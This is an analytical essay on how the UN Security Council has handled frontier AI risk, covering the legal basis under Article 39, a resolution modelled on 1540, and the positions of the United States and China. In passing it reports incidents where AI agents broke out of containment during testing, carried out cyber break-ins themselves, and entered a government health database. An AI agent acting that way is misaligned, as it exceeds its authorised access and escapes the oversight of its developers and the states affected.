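AFP's *OpenAI's Sam Altman to Brief UNSC Amid Growing Calls for AI Safeguards* (2026) reported that António Guterres, the Secretary-General, called in mid-September for coordinated international action on AI risks. Days before the General Assembly's session opened, he named runaway AI as one of three existential threats, along with the climate crisis and deepening inequality.

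In November he was more specific. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he asked governments to agree on common baselines for frontier AI systems, common methods for evaluating and verifying risks, and the safeguards those risks require. He also asked them to work towards a multilateral framework for managing AI risk, with "credible and independent oversight". Like Bengio, he cited aviation, medicine and nuclear energy as technologies that people trust because their makers are accountable for them.

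In calling for oversight, Guterres revived part of what he had wanted in 2023, when he welcomed the idea of a UN agency for AI. He had left it out of his priorities for the Council in 2025. This time he did not say which institution should be responsible. He told governments to cooperate through the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, but neither body has oversight powers, so governments would have to give them to one of the two or assign oversight to another institution.

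He told the Council that it had a special duty to ensure that competition over new technologies did not destabilise peace, and that the countries with the greatest AI capabilities carried the greatest responsibility. He described the competition as an uncontrolled race driven by commercial interests and geopolitical rivalry. He also called the possible integration of AI into nuclear command systems "a recipe for catastrophe" and repeated that only humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

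Guterres also set a deadline, apparently before the debate began. Early that morning, New York time, Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reported that he wanted governments to draw up a framework for managing AI risks, open to every country, within twelve months, or by about November 2027. The timing makes some sense because the deadline falls after the next Global Dialogue and early in the Assembly session that is due to review the Global Digital Compact. But Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to decide how hard to press for the framework.

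His earlier deadline is a discouraging precedent. In 2023 he asked for a treaty on lethal autonomous weapons by 2026. UN News' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) reported that around 100 countries tried in Geneva, in the week before the November debate, to start negotiations on a binding agreement and failed. Frontier AI is in one way a harder subject for a treaty, because governments have discussed autonomous weapons for years but have barely begun to discuss what a common baseline for a general-purpose model would contain.

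### No agreed text

No resolution or presidential statement is known to have come out of either meeting. Barrot, who had good reason to publicise any result, wrote five weeks after the September meeting that it was the first step in an international effort at regulation that would take time but was irreversible. He could not point to more because the United States opposed any new structure of global governance and Russia wanted each state to decide on its own controls. Xinhua's Chinese service reported both positions from the governments' speeches (Shang and Tan, 2026, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*).

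According to UN News' *Security Council LIVE* (2026), Council members were due on 11 September to adopt their first presidential statement on terrorism in five years, after reportedly tense talks in which they disputed the wording on new technology, among other points. Almost any text on frontier AI would be more contentious, because no member defends terrorism.

The Council's informal expert group on technology, peace and security met for the first time on 18 November, six days before the debate, UN News reported. The group gives members a way to keep discussing AI in months when the country holding the presidency has other priorities. Its subject is broader than that of the AI working group Yi Zeng proposed in 2023, and because it is informal, it cannot make decisions for the Council.

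## Whether AI risk counts as a threat to the peace

Before the Council could oblige every government to control frontier AI, it would have to find under Article 39 of the Charter that some danger from AI is a "threat to the peace". An informal expert group needs no legal basis beyond its members' willingness to attend.

### From a finding to a binding order

Under Article 39, the Council determines whether a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression exists. A threat is the broadest of these and can exist before any violence, so an AI case would almost certainly rest on it. Once the Council has found that one of the three exists, it can recommend steps or impose binding measures.

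Article 41 covers measures short of armed force. It gives cutting trade, communications and diplomatic relations as examples, and the Council has also used it to create criminal tribunals. Article 42 allows military action if the Council considers Article 41 measures inadequate. Article 41 is the relevant article for AI because the Council could use it to order governments to pass laws, share information or stop supplying a particular buyer.

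Article 25 then obliges every member state to carry out the decision. Under Article 103, that duty overrides obligations under other treaties. Article 2(7) normally keeps the UN out of countries' domestic affairs, but makes an exception for enforcement measures under Chapter VII. A government therefore could not refuse to comply on the ground that it alone may regulate its AI companies.

The Council does not have to find a threat to the peace before it holds a debate or, under Article 34, investigates any situation that might lead to friction between states. So a country can consistently welcome the Council's discussions of AI while denying that AI is such a threat.

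### Who can review a finding

The Charter does not define a threat to the peace, and its drafters left the Council to judge each case. In practice, a threat is whatever at least nine members agree to call one, provided no permanent member votes against. The legal limits on this discretion are vague. The UN's purposes and principles rule out a finding made in bad faith, but they would probably not rule out a finding about a technology that might kill large numbers of people.

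No court has a general power to review the Council's decisions. The International Court of Justice said in its 1971 opinion on Namibia that it had no such power. In 1992, Libya asked the Court for protection against American and British pressure to hand over two suspects in the Lockerbie bombing. While the judges were considering the request, the Council ordered Libya to comply. The Court then refused Libya's request because the Council's order appeared to override the treaty on which Libya relied. The parties later dropped the case, so the Court never ruled on whether the Council had exceeded its powers.

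Two other courts went further. In 1995 the appeals chamber of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal considered a claim by a defendant, Duško Tadić, that the Council had no power to create the tribunal. The judges rejected his challenge and described a threat to the peace as a largely political concept, but they held that the Council is bound by law. In 2008 the European Court of Justice annulled the European Union's freeze on the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman on the Council's sanctions list, because he had had no fair chance to defend himself. The court reviewed only the EU's regulation, not the Council's resolution.

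A court is unlikely to stop the Council from finding that AI risk is a threat to the peace. A company could still challenge the national or European law implementing the Council's decision, particularly if the Council had named the company.

### How far the Council has stretched the term

The Council has applied the term "threat to the peace" to much more than invasions. In January 1992 its members declared that economic, social, humanitarian and ecological sources of instability had become threats to peace and security. Three later resolutions are closer precedents for a decision on AI.

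On 28 September 2001, seventeen days after the attacks on New York and Washington, the Council unanimously adopted resolution 1373, which called any act of international terrorism a threat to the peace. The Council ordered all states to criminalise the financing of terrorism, freeze terrorists' assets and deny them safe haven, and it set up a committee of all fifteen members to monitor compliance. Earlier sanctions had mostly concerned a particular country or group. The duties in resolution 1373 were general and had no end date, like those in a treaty, but states did not have to ratify them.

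Part of the AI problem already falls under this finding. Prokerala's *UNSC calls for new strategies to counter terrorists using AI, drones* (2026) reports that on 11 September 2026, the 25th anniversary of the 9/11 attacks, the Council again called terrorism an "acute threat" and asked for an effective system to counter terrorists' use of new technologies, including AI. Prokerala describes the text as a press statement, not the presidential statement that members had been due to adopt.

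Resolution 1540 of April 2004 extended the method to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. It affirmed that their proliferation is a threat to the peace, and it required every state to prohibit non-state actors from making or acquiring them and to control related materials. Investigators had just exposed the network through which the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan sold nuclear technology, and existing treaties dealt mainly with the conduct of states. Very few non-state groups had ever used any of these weapons, so the Council was acting largely against a future danger.

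In resolution 2177 of September 2014, the Council determined that the Ebola outbreak in Africa was a threat to international peace and security, although no one had caused it on purpose. It reasoned that the outbreak could undo peacebuilding in countries recovering from civil war and cause unrest. About 130 states co-sponsored the resolution, but the Council imposed no sanctions and mostly urged governments to send help and lift travel restrictions. It was more cautious about COVID-19, which it called only "likely to endanger" peace and security in 2020, although that disease killed far more people.

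Catastrophic misuse of AI is legally the easier case, because resolution 1540 already treats the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons as a threat to the peace. Loss of control is harder because it has no human enemy behind it and no severe case has happened. Ebola had no human enemy either, but it had already killed more than 2,000 people when the Council adopted resolution 2177. For loss of control, the Council would have to act before the harm occurred, as in resolution 1540, and without an aggressor, as in resolution 2177. No rule forbids this, though a 2021 draft resolution on climate change, another slow danger without an enemy, failed.

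### France's argument for jurisdiction

At the September 2026 meeting, France argued that AI makes dual-use expertise (knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses) more accessible in the cyber, biological and chemical fields. The Center on International Cooperation explains that, on this reasoning, the technology falls within the Council's purview. The centre's short summary leaves out two necessary steps of the argument, which in full would run roughly as follows.

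1. AI makes dangerous expertise easier to obtain.
2. Easier access makes mass harm across borders more likely.
3. Preventing such harm is part of the Council's responsibility for peace and security.
4. Therefore AI falls within the Council's purview.

The claim about expertise has more support now than it did in 2023. There was then a good objection to it, that much of the information is already in libraries and online and a would-be attacker mainly lacks materials and laboratory skill. *New technologies and AI* (Punzi 2024) notes that OpenAI at that time rated its models' help with weapons of mass destruction as low, about the same as a search engine's. By mid-2025, both OpenAI and Anthropic had put stronger safeguards on new models because they could not rule out that these would help a novice make biological weapons. The evidence is stronger still for cyberattacks, since AI agents carried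 out the break-ins of summer 2026 themselves.

More people will not necessarily come to harm, because defenders get the same tools. A model can help a software company repair a flaw before anyone exploits it. This is less reassuring in biology, where someone might design a pathogen in weeks, while a vaccine still has to be tested and manufactured. France needs to show only a serious added risk, and that claim seems reasonable, at least for biology.

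The claim about the Council's responsibility might be too broad, because university chemistry courses also spread dual-use expertise and nobody thinks they threaten the peace. Brazil made a similar objection in 2023, arguing that a mostly civilian technology was not a matter for the Council. Russia also questioned whether the Council should discuss AI (ThePrint, *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence*). The best reply is that the Council can limit its finding to the weapons and attacks that AI makes possible, without calling AI itself a threat, just as resolution 1540 does not treat ordinary chemistry as one.

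This reply works better for biology and chemistry than for cyberattacks. Resolution 1540 does not mention cyber weapons, and the Council has not yet declared a cyberattack alone to be a threat to the peace. Britain made a related argument in 2024 that treats the fields together. Woodward told the Council, in *The UK is committed to ensuring that technological progress serves as a force for peace*, that advances in AI, engineering biology and neurotechnology create risks that can affect peace and security, particularly where they intersect.

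The conclusion is also ambiguous. If "purview" means that the Council may debate AI, France hardly needed the argument, since nine votes are enough for that. If it means that the Council may bind states, France still has to establish a threat under Article 39.

Dual-use expertise also has little to do with loss of control, the meeting's main subject. Barrot gave a separate reason for the Council to address loss of control. He wrote that models acting outside the limits set by their designers are a very real threat, and that France had judged the risk serious enough for the Council to take up. His argument rests on the gravity of the danger and doesn't require a malicious user. It is closer to the reasoning on Ebola, and it is open to the objection that the summer's incidents did limited damage.

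By the November debate, France's list of dangers had grown. Kilani (2026), in *La France appelle à un encadrement international renforcé de l’intelligence artificielle*, reports that the French ambassador, Jérôme Bonnafont, mentioned automated attacks on critical infrastructure, the use of AI to design ballistic missiles, and competition for the scarce raw materials that AI needs. The Council is used to dealing with missiles and rivalry over resources, but a finding that either threatens the peace would give it no reason to regulate how a company tests its models.

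### A resolution modelled on 1540

A member that accepted the narrower version of France's argument could draft a resolution that borrows most of its structure from resolution 1540.

- **Finding.** The use of frontier AI by non-state actors to make weapons of mass destruction or disable critical infrastructure is a threat to international peace and security. So is the operation of frontier systems that their developers cannot reliably stop. The Council acts under Chapter VII.
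- **Prohibition.** Every state must refrain from helping non-state actors to use AI for these purposes, and must make such use a crime.
- **Controls on developers.** Every state must require frontier developers in its territory to test models for dangerous capabilities before release, contain agents during tests and protect models against theft.
- **Incidents.** Every state must require developers to report serious incidents promptly, and must warn any other state affected.
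- **Committee.** A committee of all fifteen members, with a small group of experts, receives a national report from each state within six months and arranges help for states that ask for it.
- **Peaceful use.** Nothing in the resolution restricts access to AI for peaceful purposes.

The incident rule follows what the September briefers wanted, including Altman's request for a system to classify and report incidents. The controls are weaker than the licensing Bengio proposed because they let each government choose its own method.

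A Council resolution on AI would address governments, but the companies would have to change their behaviour. Resolution 1540 defines a non-state actor as a person or entity "not acting under the lawful authority of any State" in the activity concerned. The usual examples are terrorists and smugglers, whom no government defends. OpenAI and Anthropic are non-state actors in the everyday sense, but they operate lawfully inside a permanent member, and their government regards them as national assets. A draft resolution that used the 1540 definition would therefore need a separate category for developers. The definition would also miss government laboratories, including military ones.

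The draft fits misuse fairly well. States already accept that private groups must not have biological weapons, and a careless developer could not escape a rule that applies everywhere by moving to another country. The Council could even leave out most of the draft and amend resolution 1540, as Punzi recommends. She points out that an autonomous AI system already counts as a "means of delivery" under the resolution if it is specially designed to deliver such weapons. She thinks the text otherwise doesn't cover dual-use technology and calls this an important gap.

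Security Council Resolution 1540 defines "related materials" to include technology that "could be used" to design or produce nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, provided that a relevant treaty, multilateral arrangement or national control list covers it. A government could therefore bring a dangerous AI model within the resolution by adding it to its own list, but no state has to do so.

If the draft had been in force during the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, American law would have had to require OpenAI to contain its agents during the test. If the containment had still failed, OpenAI would have reported the incident to the American government, which would have warned France if French systems or users were affected. The committee would later have read about it in a national report. This would have been better than letting the companies decide what to disclose. But if Washington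 had reported that its existing laws were adequate, the committee could have done little more than ask questions.

Governments have not agreed on how to define the AI models and incidents that a Security Council resolution would cover. When they apply resolution 1540, they can consult long-standing lists of chemicals, pathogens and nuclear equipment. For AI, European Union law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, while California's frontier AI law sets its threshold at 10^26. Both thresholds will miss dangerous models as developers learn to do more with less computing power. "Incident" is also hard to define, because a rule that covered every failed test would produce more reports than the committee could handle.

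The committee would also have no inspectors. The 1540 committee has none either, but other international bodies can send inspectors to check nuclear and chemical materials. Nobody inspects AI developers on behalf of the UN. Containment would be the draft's weakest duty, because outsiders could verify it only by examining a company's systems. If the Council did not define containment, each government would decide what counted.

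Many states would also object to the Council making general law. When members discussed resolution 1540 in 2004, India warned that the Council was taking on a legislative role that the Charter did not give it, and Pakistan argued that a body where five nuclear powers hold vetoes was a poor choice to oversee non-proliferation. States normally make permanent rules by treaty, which each of them is free to reject. Supporters answered that a treaty would take years and would not bind states that stayed out. Pakistan, then an elected member, voted for the resolution, and nearly all states have since sent at least one report to the committee it set up.

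Smaller states would have less reason to complain of unequal burdens under a resolution on frontier AI. In 2004 the five permanent members kept their own arsenals and gave most of the new work to other states. An AI resolution would put its heaviest duties on the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are, and either country could veto it. Smaller states might still fear losing access to the technology.

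### Whether states already have a duty to regulate

The complaint about lawmaking would be weaker if the resolution only spelled out a duty that states already had. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, three law professors at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, argue that states already have such a duty. They note that scientists disagree about the probability that AI will cause human extinction, but generally do not put it at zero. They then apply the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty does not justify postponing preventive measures when the harm could be serious and irreversible.

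Druzin and colleagues regard this as a general principle of international law, and therefore binding beyond the environmental treaties where it usually appears. Human rights law also includes a right to life, which obliges states to protect people as well as to refrain from killing them. They argue that the principle and this right together create a positive duty to regulate AI to reduce the risk of extinction. They add that existing measures, including the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's AI convention, deal with other risks and do not fulfil this duty.

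The weakest part of the case is the status of the precautionary principle. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still debate its exact scope. The International Court of Justice said in 2010 that a precautionary approach may help in interpreting a treaty, without calling it a rule that binds all states. In 2011 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea saw a trend towards making it customary law, but did not say the trend was complete.

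The treaty basis is also weakest for the states that matter most, China and the United States. China has signed but not ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main treaty protecting the right to life. The United States has ratified it but has long denied that it applies outside American territory, so it would dispute a duty to protect people abroad from an American company's model. Even a state that accepted the duty could argue that voluntary safety standards met it.

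None of this would determine the Council's powers. The Council can find a threat to the peace when no state has broken the law, as it did with Ebola, and a breach of human rights law is not by itself such a threat. If Druzin and colleagues are right, their argument would be useful in the Council mainly for answering governments that claimed the draft's duties were invented.

### The gaps in the Council's own machinery

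The Center on International Cooperation's *The United Nations Security Council in the Age of AI Conflict*, which has the subtitle *Aware but Unwired*, approaches the problem from the practical side. Its authors concentrate on AI in conflicts more than on frontier models, and they find five gaps:

1. The Council has no structured access to technical experts on AI risks.
2. It does not consistently consider AI in its work on particular countries.
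3. Its existing mechanisms struggle to establish who is responsible when AI causes harm.
4. It has not worked out what AI means for findings under Article 39.
5. It lags behind the rest of the UN in using AI for its own work, such as conflict prevention, peace operations and monitoring sanctions.

The Council's founders designed it to deal with identifiable actors to whom it could attribute conduct, which leaves a gap over responsibility when an AI agent escapes human control. Investigators may know which company built the agent and still disagree about whether the company, the user or the state that failed to regulate them should answer for the damage. The Council can make an Article 39 finding without naming a culprit, but it has to identify a target to impose sanctions.

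The Center on International Cooperation thinks a new committee or agenda item on AI is not achievable for now, because the permanent members do not agree on one. It recommends regular briefings, more use of existing expert groups and a clarification of how AI relates to Article 39. It expects the least resistance to the use of AI in the Council's own work. Members held an informal dialogue on that subject on 2 September 2026, three weeks before the meeting on loss of control. However, using AI for tasks such as monitoring ceasefires would not bring the Council closer to regulating the companies that make it.

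The centre also sees legal value in the debates. When states repeat an idea such as "meaningful human control" in the Council, the General Assembly and elsewhere, they give evidence of a shared legal conviction. Together with consistent practice, that conviction can become customary law. The process is slow, and a state that persistently objects while a rule is forming can avoid being bound by it. Governments must also mean the same thing by the phrase, which in the Council has usually referred to weapons.

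The paper concludes that the Council mostly has the machinery to engage with AI but lacks the political will to adapt it. That is probably true for briefings and work on particular countries. For frontier AI, the machinery is missing too, because even a willing Council would have no agreed definition of a dangerous model and no inspectors to look for one in laboratories.

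## The United States in the Council: from convening the debate to rejecting global governance

The United States has changed its position on AI in the Council more than any other permanent member. In December 2024 its secretary of state chaired a Council meeting on how to govern AI. Nine months later, a representative of the next president rejected global governance of AI there.

### Under Biden: shared norms, none of them binding

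In July 2023, Jeffrey DeLaurentis, a senior diplomat at the American mission, said on behalf of the United States that no member state should use AI to censor or repress people. He also warned that AI could intensify conflicts by spreading misinformation and aiding cyberattacks, according to the United Nations' *International Community Must Urgently Confront New Reality of Generative, Artificial Intelligence*. President Biden had met the leading AI companies that May to stress that they were responsible for making their systems safe.

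DeLaurentis asked only that all states endorse a declaration on the responsible military use of AI, which the United States had proposed earlier that year. The declaration has no legal force. More than fifty states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but China and Russia had not.

The United States did more in the General Assembly than in the Council. In March 2024 the Assembly adopted an American resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI without a vote. More than 120 countries co-sponsored it, including China. A few months later the United States co-sponsored a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity. Neither resolution is binding or covers military uses. In September 2024 the United States also joined the consensus on the Global Digital Compact, in which all 193 member states committed themselves to more cooperation on AI (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the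 United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*).

When Antony Blinken chaired the Council in December 2024, Britain's deputy ambassador thanked him for American leadership and cited the General Assembly resolution as the first on AI (Kariuki, in *AI presents significant opportunities to support international peace and security*). Blinken, who had a month left in office, wanted governments to agree on rules for safe and trustworthy AI and criticised regimes that use AI to track journalists and dissidents.

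### Under Trump: no centralised control

On his first day back in office in January 2025, Donald Trump revoked a Biden order that had required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. In February, Vice President JD Vance told the Paris AI summit to think less about safety and more about opportunity, and the United States declined to sign the summit's final text.

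Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, brought this view to the Council in September 2025. In a speech of less than five minutes, he said that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies "to assert centralized control and global governance of AI". This wording appears in Klare and in the written statement quoted in Nonzero's *Trump’s Dangerous AI Nationalism*, but the United Nations summary has "centralized control in global governance", which would leave room for global governance without a central authority. Kratsios ruled that out in February 2026, when he told an AI summit in New Delhi, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026)).

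In the rest of the 2025 speech, Kratsios described what the United States wanted instead. According to the United Nations transcript, he offered allies and trading partners complete packages of American AI technology to build their own national systems. He said that AI would help soldiers and statesmen make better decisions faster, and that its use in American national security would meet the privacy and civil liberties standards of American law. The UN still launched its Global Dialogue the next day. In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the Scientific Panel's forty members by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay opposed.

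The day before the Council's September 2026 meeting, Trump told the General Assembly that international oversight of AI was a "globalist scheme", and that the people who had warned about global warming were now saying AI would kill everyone (Roytburg, 2026, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*). Kratsios was milder in the Council. He said that worries about control of AI were "not a reason to pause its further development" or to constrain it with a new global structure (Borenstein and Peltz, Associated Press). He also warned that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted by the Center on International Cooperation).

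In 2025 Kratsios dismissed existential risk as an ideological fixation. A year later he objected to a pause as a remedy, a position a government could hold while taking the danger seriously. But the four briefers had not mainly asked for a pause. Most of them wanted common tests and incident notifications, which require neither a pause nor a new world body.

### How much really changed

Washington's trust in UN processes has collapsed under Trump. The Biden administration negotiated texts with all the other members and valued their agreement even when nothing in it was enforceable. The Trump administration considers the process itself dangerous because non-binding talks may lead to rules. Its distrust extends beyond AI. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) notes that Trump has also ordered officials to withdraw from several international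 bodies and cut funding for others. Better evidence about AI risk might therefore do little to change his administration's view of the UN.

The United States still supports shared norms for AI, but now among a narrower group of countries that it has chosen. In June 2026 it presented a Declaration on AI Opportunity, an international text on how to govern AI, at the second summit of Pax Silica in Washington. Pax Silica is a group of countries that the United States has brought together to secure the supply chains behind AI. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, said at the summit that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction" (IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026)).

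Other parts of American policy stayed the same under both presidents. Both wanted American companies to lead in AI, and both objected to its use as a tool of repression. Kratsios warned in 2025 that its misuse could strengthen "systems of political control and social engineering", and DeLaurentis had said something similar two years before. Neither president's representatives asked the Council for binding rules. The Biden administration preferred political declarations and opposed a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. A future president who returned to Biden's policy would probably agree to a presidential statement on AI, but might still refuse a Chapter VII resolution on how American companies must test their models.

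That is a reason not to exaggerate what the Council lost in 2025. Even Nonzero, which attacked Kratsios's speech, conceded that before it, effective global governance of AI could hardly have been further from reality.

### The American reasons and the replies to them

Kratsios's main argument was about sovereignty. He told the Council that a better world would come from the freedom of citizens and the independence of nations, not from "bureaucratic management". He added that broad overregulation centralises power and makes it more likely that someone will use AI for "tyranny and conquest". The Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI*, a sympathetic commentary, took his message to be that the UN would not dictate American policy.

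The concern about centralisation should be taken more seriously than it usually is, because a world regulator that decided who may train powerful models would itself hold enormous power. Bengio also fears the concentration of power.

But the sovereignty argument is a weak objection to the Security Council, because the veto prevents the Council from binding the United States against its will. Almost no other state has that much protection there. Washington has also willingly used the Council to bind others, as with resolution 1540, which began as an American proposal. A lack of rules can also weaken sovereignty, as when an American company's agent got into a government health database without Australia's agreement.

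The fear of losing an advantage is easier to defend. Trump told the General Assembly that he would not "stifle growth of something that will be bigger than the industrial revolution". If the United States slowed down alone, China could catch up. Even a rule that applied to everyone might affect them unequally. For example, a limit on computing power would first constrain whoever was ahead.

A limit that both countries kept need not change which of them is ahead, but each would have to be able to check the other's compliance, and governments do not yet have reliable ways to do that. The American fear is therefore a reasonable objection to a pause or a cap on training. It is a much weaker objection to incident reports or tests before release, which would burden companies far less and would also reveal something about foreign developers.

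American officials also distrust bodies in which rivals have an equal say. Nextgov describes the White House as unwilling to let transnational organisations write standards that Russia and China could shape. This worry has some basis. *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) describes a diplomatic offensive by China and points to a UN meeting on 5 May 2026 that its vice minister of science and technology took part in. In the General Assembly, China's vote counts as much as America's, and China has more support from developing countries on this subject.

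But staying away makes that problem worse. In 2024 the United States got its own text through the Assembly by negotiating, with China as a co-sponsor. In 2026 it voted against the Panel's members and lost by 115 votes. Its position is stronger in the Council, where China cannot get anything adopted if the United States objects. But the veto cannot stop expectations from building up slowly through speeches and reports. This is presumably what Kratsios meant by drift, and Guterres's call two months later for a multilateral framework with independent oversight suggests that the drift was real.

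Finally, the administration thinks it can achieve more with partners it chooses. Small groups of friendly countries agree faster, and the members of Pax Silica have a practical reason to cooperate because they depend on one another for parts of the supply chain. This may well be the better method for selling technology or securing minerals, but it does not work for preventing loss of control over AI. An agreement among America's friends would not make a Chinese laboratory contain its AI agents, and the administration has in effect accepted this by opening talks with Beijing on AI incidents.

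### What the position rules out

As long as the policy stands, the United States would almost certainly veto a resolution that gave the Council authority over AI developers, and would oppose a regulator elsewhere in the UN. That rules out the oversight Guterres wants and the part of a 1540-style resolution that would prescribe controls on developers. A new Council committee on AI would probably fail too, because Kratsios spoke against that kind of structure.

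He did not reject dialogue itself, and the United States sent him to the Council two years in a row. According to Nextgov, a State Department official said in June 2026 that there was value in coordinating on "real-world harms" but opposed global standards. Channels for sharing warnings about AI incidents fit that description, since a government can pass on a warning without accepting anyone's authority.

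Narrow bans may also be compatible with the US position. The day before Kratsios's speech in September 2025, Trump told the General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with an AI verification system, and that he hoped the UN could play a constructive role. The United States also consented to the Council's September 2026 press statement on terrorism, which covered terrorists' use of AI. A resolution that only required states to keep AI-assisted biological weapons from terrorists, and left the work to the existing 1540 committee, would not contradict anything Kratsios has said in the Council. It is unclear whether the United States would vote for such a resolution, but it could abstain.

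Loss of control has no such opening, because any serious measure against it would involve rules for American laboratories.

### Pressure at home

Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, calls the administration and its allies lonely in insisting that American AI must accelerate without ground rules from governments, and contrasts Trump even with Xi Jinping. That fairly describes the speeches in New York. About twenty countries had just called for a global body to strengthen oversight (Hallas (2026), in *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI*). But China did not join them either, and the United States can still use its veto in the Council even when it is isolated.

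Pressure from the American laboratories is more awkward for the administration, which says it is protecting their lead. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei asked AI companies to improve their models more slowly and to give independent evaluators complete access. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the idea, though Stokel-Walker notes that they did not help work out the details. Jensen Huang, whose company, Nvidia, sells the chips the laboratories train on, called the fears overblown.

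Trump replied on social media that the existential threat was a "hoax" and that the only safeguard AI needed was a president with a high IQ. In the same post, Roytburg reports, he singled out Amodei and claimed tremendous criminal and regulatory power over AI companies. His administration had already used some of that power: the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the administration had stalled the release of the company's Mythos model. So although the White House warns about stifling growth, it is willing to intervene in AI companies itself and objects to other governments having a say.

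This limits what the companies can achieve. They have no vote in the Council, and they have reason to fear a government that can delay their products. They also do not need the UN for most of what they want. OpenAI has asked Washington to lead on technical standards. The administration wants American AI to be the "global gold standard" and could accept that request without changing its view of the Council.

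Congress could push harder. The Democrats won both houses in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. They can then hold hearings, question the companies under oath and pass bills on testing or incident reporting. Those bills will still need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto, and his term runs until January 2029. Congress cannot tell the American ambassador how to vote in the Council, because the president gives those instructions.

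A domestic law could nevertheless turn the American concern about lost advantage into a reason to support a Council resolution. If American developers already had to test their models and report incidents, a resolution requiring every state to impose the same rules would add little to their costs while raising those of their foreign competitors.

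## China and Russia in the Council: governance by states, through the UN

The Trump administration fears that talks at the UN will drift towards global governance of AI. China says it wants such governance, led by the UN. The Center on International Cooperation wrote that the United States and China answered France "from opposite positions" at the September 2026 meeting. Like China, Russia thinks that governments should set the rules for AI and that Western countries have too much say in them, but it doubts that the Security Council should be involved at all.

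### China's position since 2023

Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador, warned the Council in July 2023 that AI must not become a "runaway horse". The South China Morning Post's *China says AI should not become a 'runaway horse'* reported that China also wanted the UN to have a central coordinating role in setting guiding principles. China Daily (2023) reported that Zhang proposed five principles: ethics first, safety and controllability, fairness, openness, and peaceful use. He added that each country should be free to make AI rules that suit its own conditions, and complained that certain developed countries were forming exclusive clubs to hold back other countries' technology. He also reminded members that China had raised emerging technologies at an Arria-formula meeting in May 2021, two years before Britain did.

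Fu Cong became China's ambassador to the UN in 2024. That October, in *Remarks by China’s Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong*, Fu (2024) told the Council that the new technological revolution brought great convenience and also new challenges to peace. In December he spoke at the meeting Antony Blinken chaired, less than three weeks after the United States had tightened its limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. He asked for human control of AI and a leading role for the UN, and objected to technological barriers.

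At the September 2025 debate, China's executive vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, told members to reject decoupling, the cutting of supply chains and "erecting high fences around a small yard", according to the United Nations transcript. The last phrase refers to "small yard, high fence", the slogan Biden's advisers used for strict protection of a short list of sensitive technologies.

Fu developed the complaint in September 2026. Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026) reports him saying that every country has the right to choose AI products according to its own needs and the market. He said that forcing countries to take sides would slow progress, split technical standards and leave systems incompatible, which he called a serious hidden danger to global security. Jiemian News' *中方强调AI发展不应政治化* (2026) reports that he also accused certain big powers of trying to monopolise technology and establish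 "digital hegemony". He didn't name the United States, but its Pax Silica group and its programme for exporting complete packages of American AI fit the description.

In the November debate, Fu again warned against technological barriers, bloc confrontation and "overstretching the concept of national security", as Xinhua reports in *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026).

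Three speakers have made the same four points for more than three years. They say that humans must keep control of AI and that the UN should be the main channel for governing it. They also say that security must go together with development, especially in poorer countries, and that no country should use blocs or export controls to keep technology from others.

Fu's claim that blocs endanger everyone is partly right. Governments cannot easily compare the risks of models they test by different standards, and hostile blocs are less likely to warn each other of an incident. But a limit on chip sales does not stop two governments from agreeing on a common test. And if Chinese developers could buy all the chips they wanted, they would probably reach dangerous capabilities sooner. China's objection to export controls is mainly economic and strategic, and would make sense even if AI carried no catastrophic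 risk.

### What China wants from the Council and from the Assembly

Ma told the Council in 2025 that its role in advancing AI governance and managing "non-traditional security risks" was indispensable. The Chinese term covers dangers other than war between states, such as terrorism and epidemics. Among the other permanent members, only Britain and France had spoken as warmly of the Council's role.

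But the tasks he gave the Council were modest. He wanted it to pay attention to the misuse of AI by terrorists, extremists and criminal networks, and to promote a joint international response. He also supported the Council exploring uses of AI in peacekeeping. On ethical norms, accountability and technical standards, he addressed the international community in general and wanted frameworks based on broad consensus.

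The next day Ma spoke at the launch of the Global Dialogue, a General Assembly body. According to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the United Nations High-level Meeting* (2025), he called for sovereign equality, with equal participation and equal decision-making for all countries. Member states have an equal say in the Assembly but not in the Council.

The two speeches are compatible if China wants the Council to deal with violent misuse and the Assembly to make the general rules. This division would suit China because it can block anything it dislikes in the Council and has majority support in the Assembly, where developing countries want access to AI and China offers help with it. More than 140 countries co-sponsored China's 2024 resolution on building AI capacity. A year later, Pakistan's defence minister praised it in the Council as the first multilaterally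 agreed blueprint for such help.

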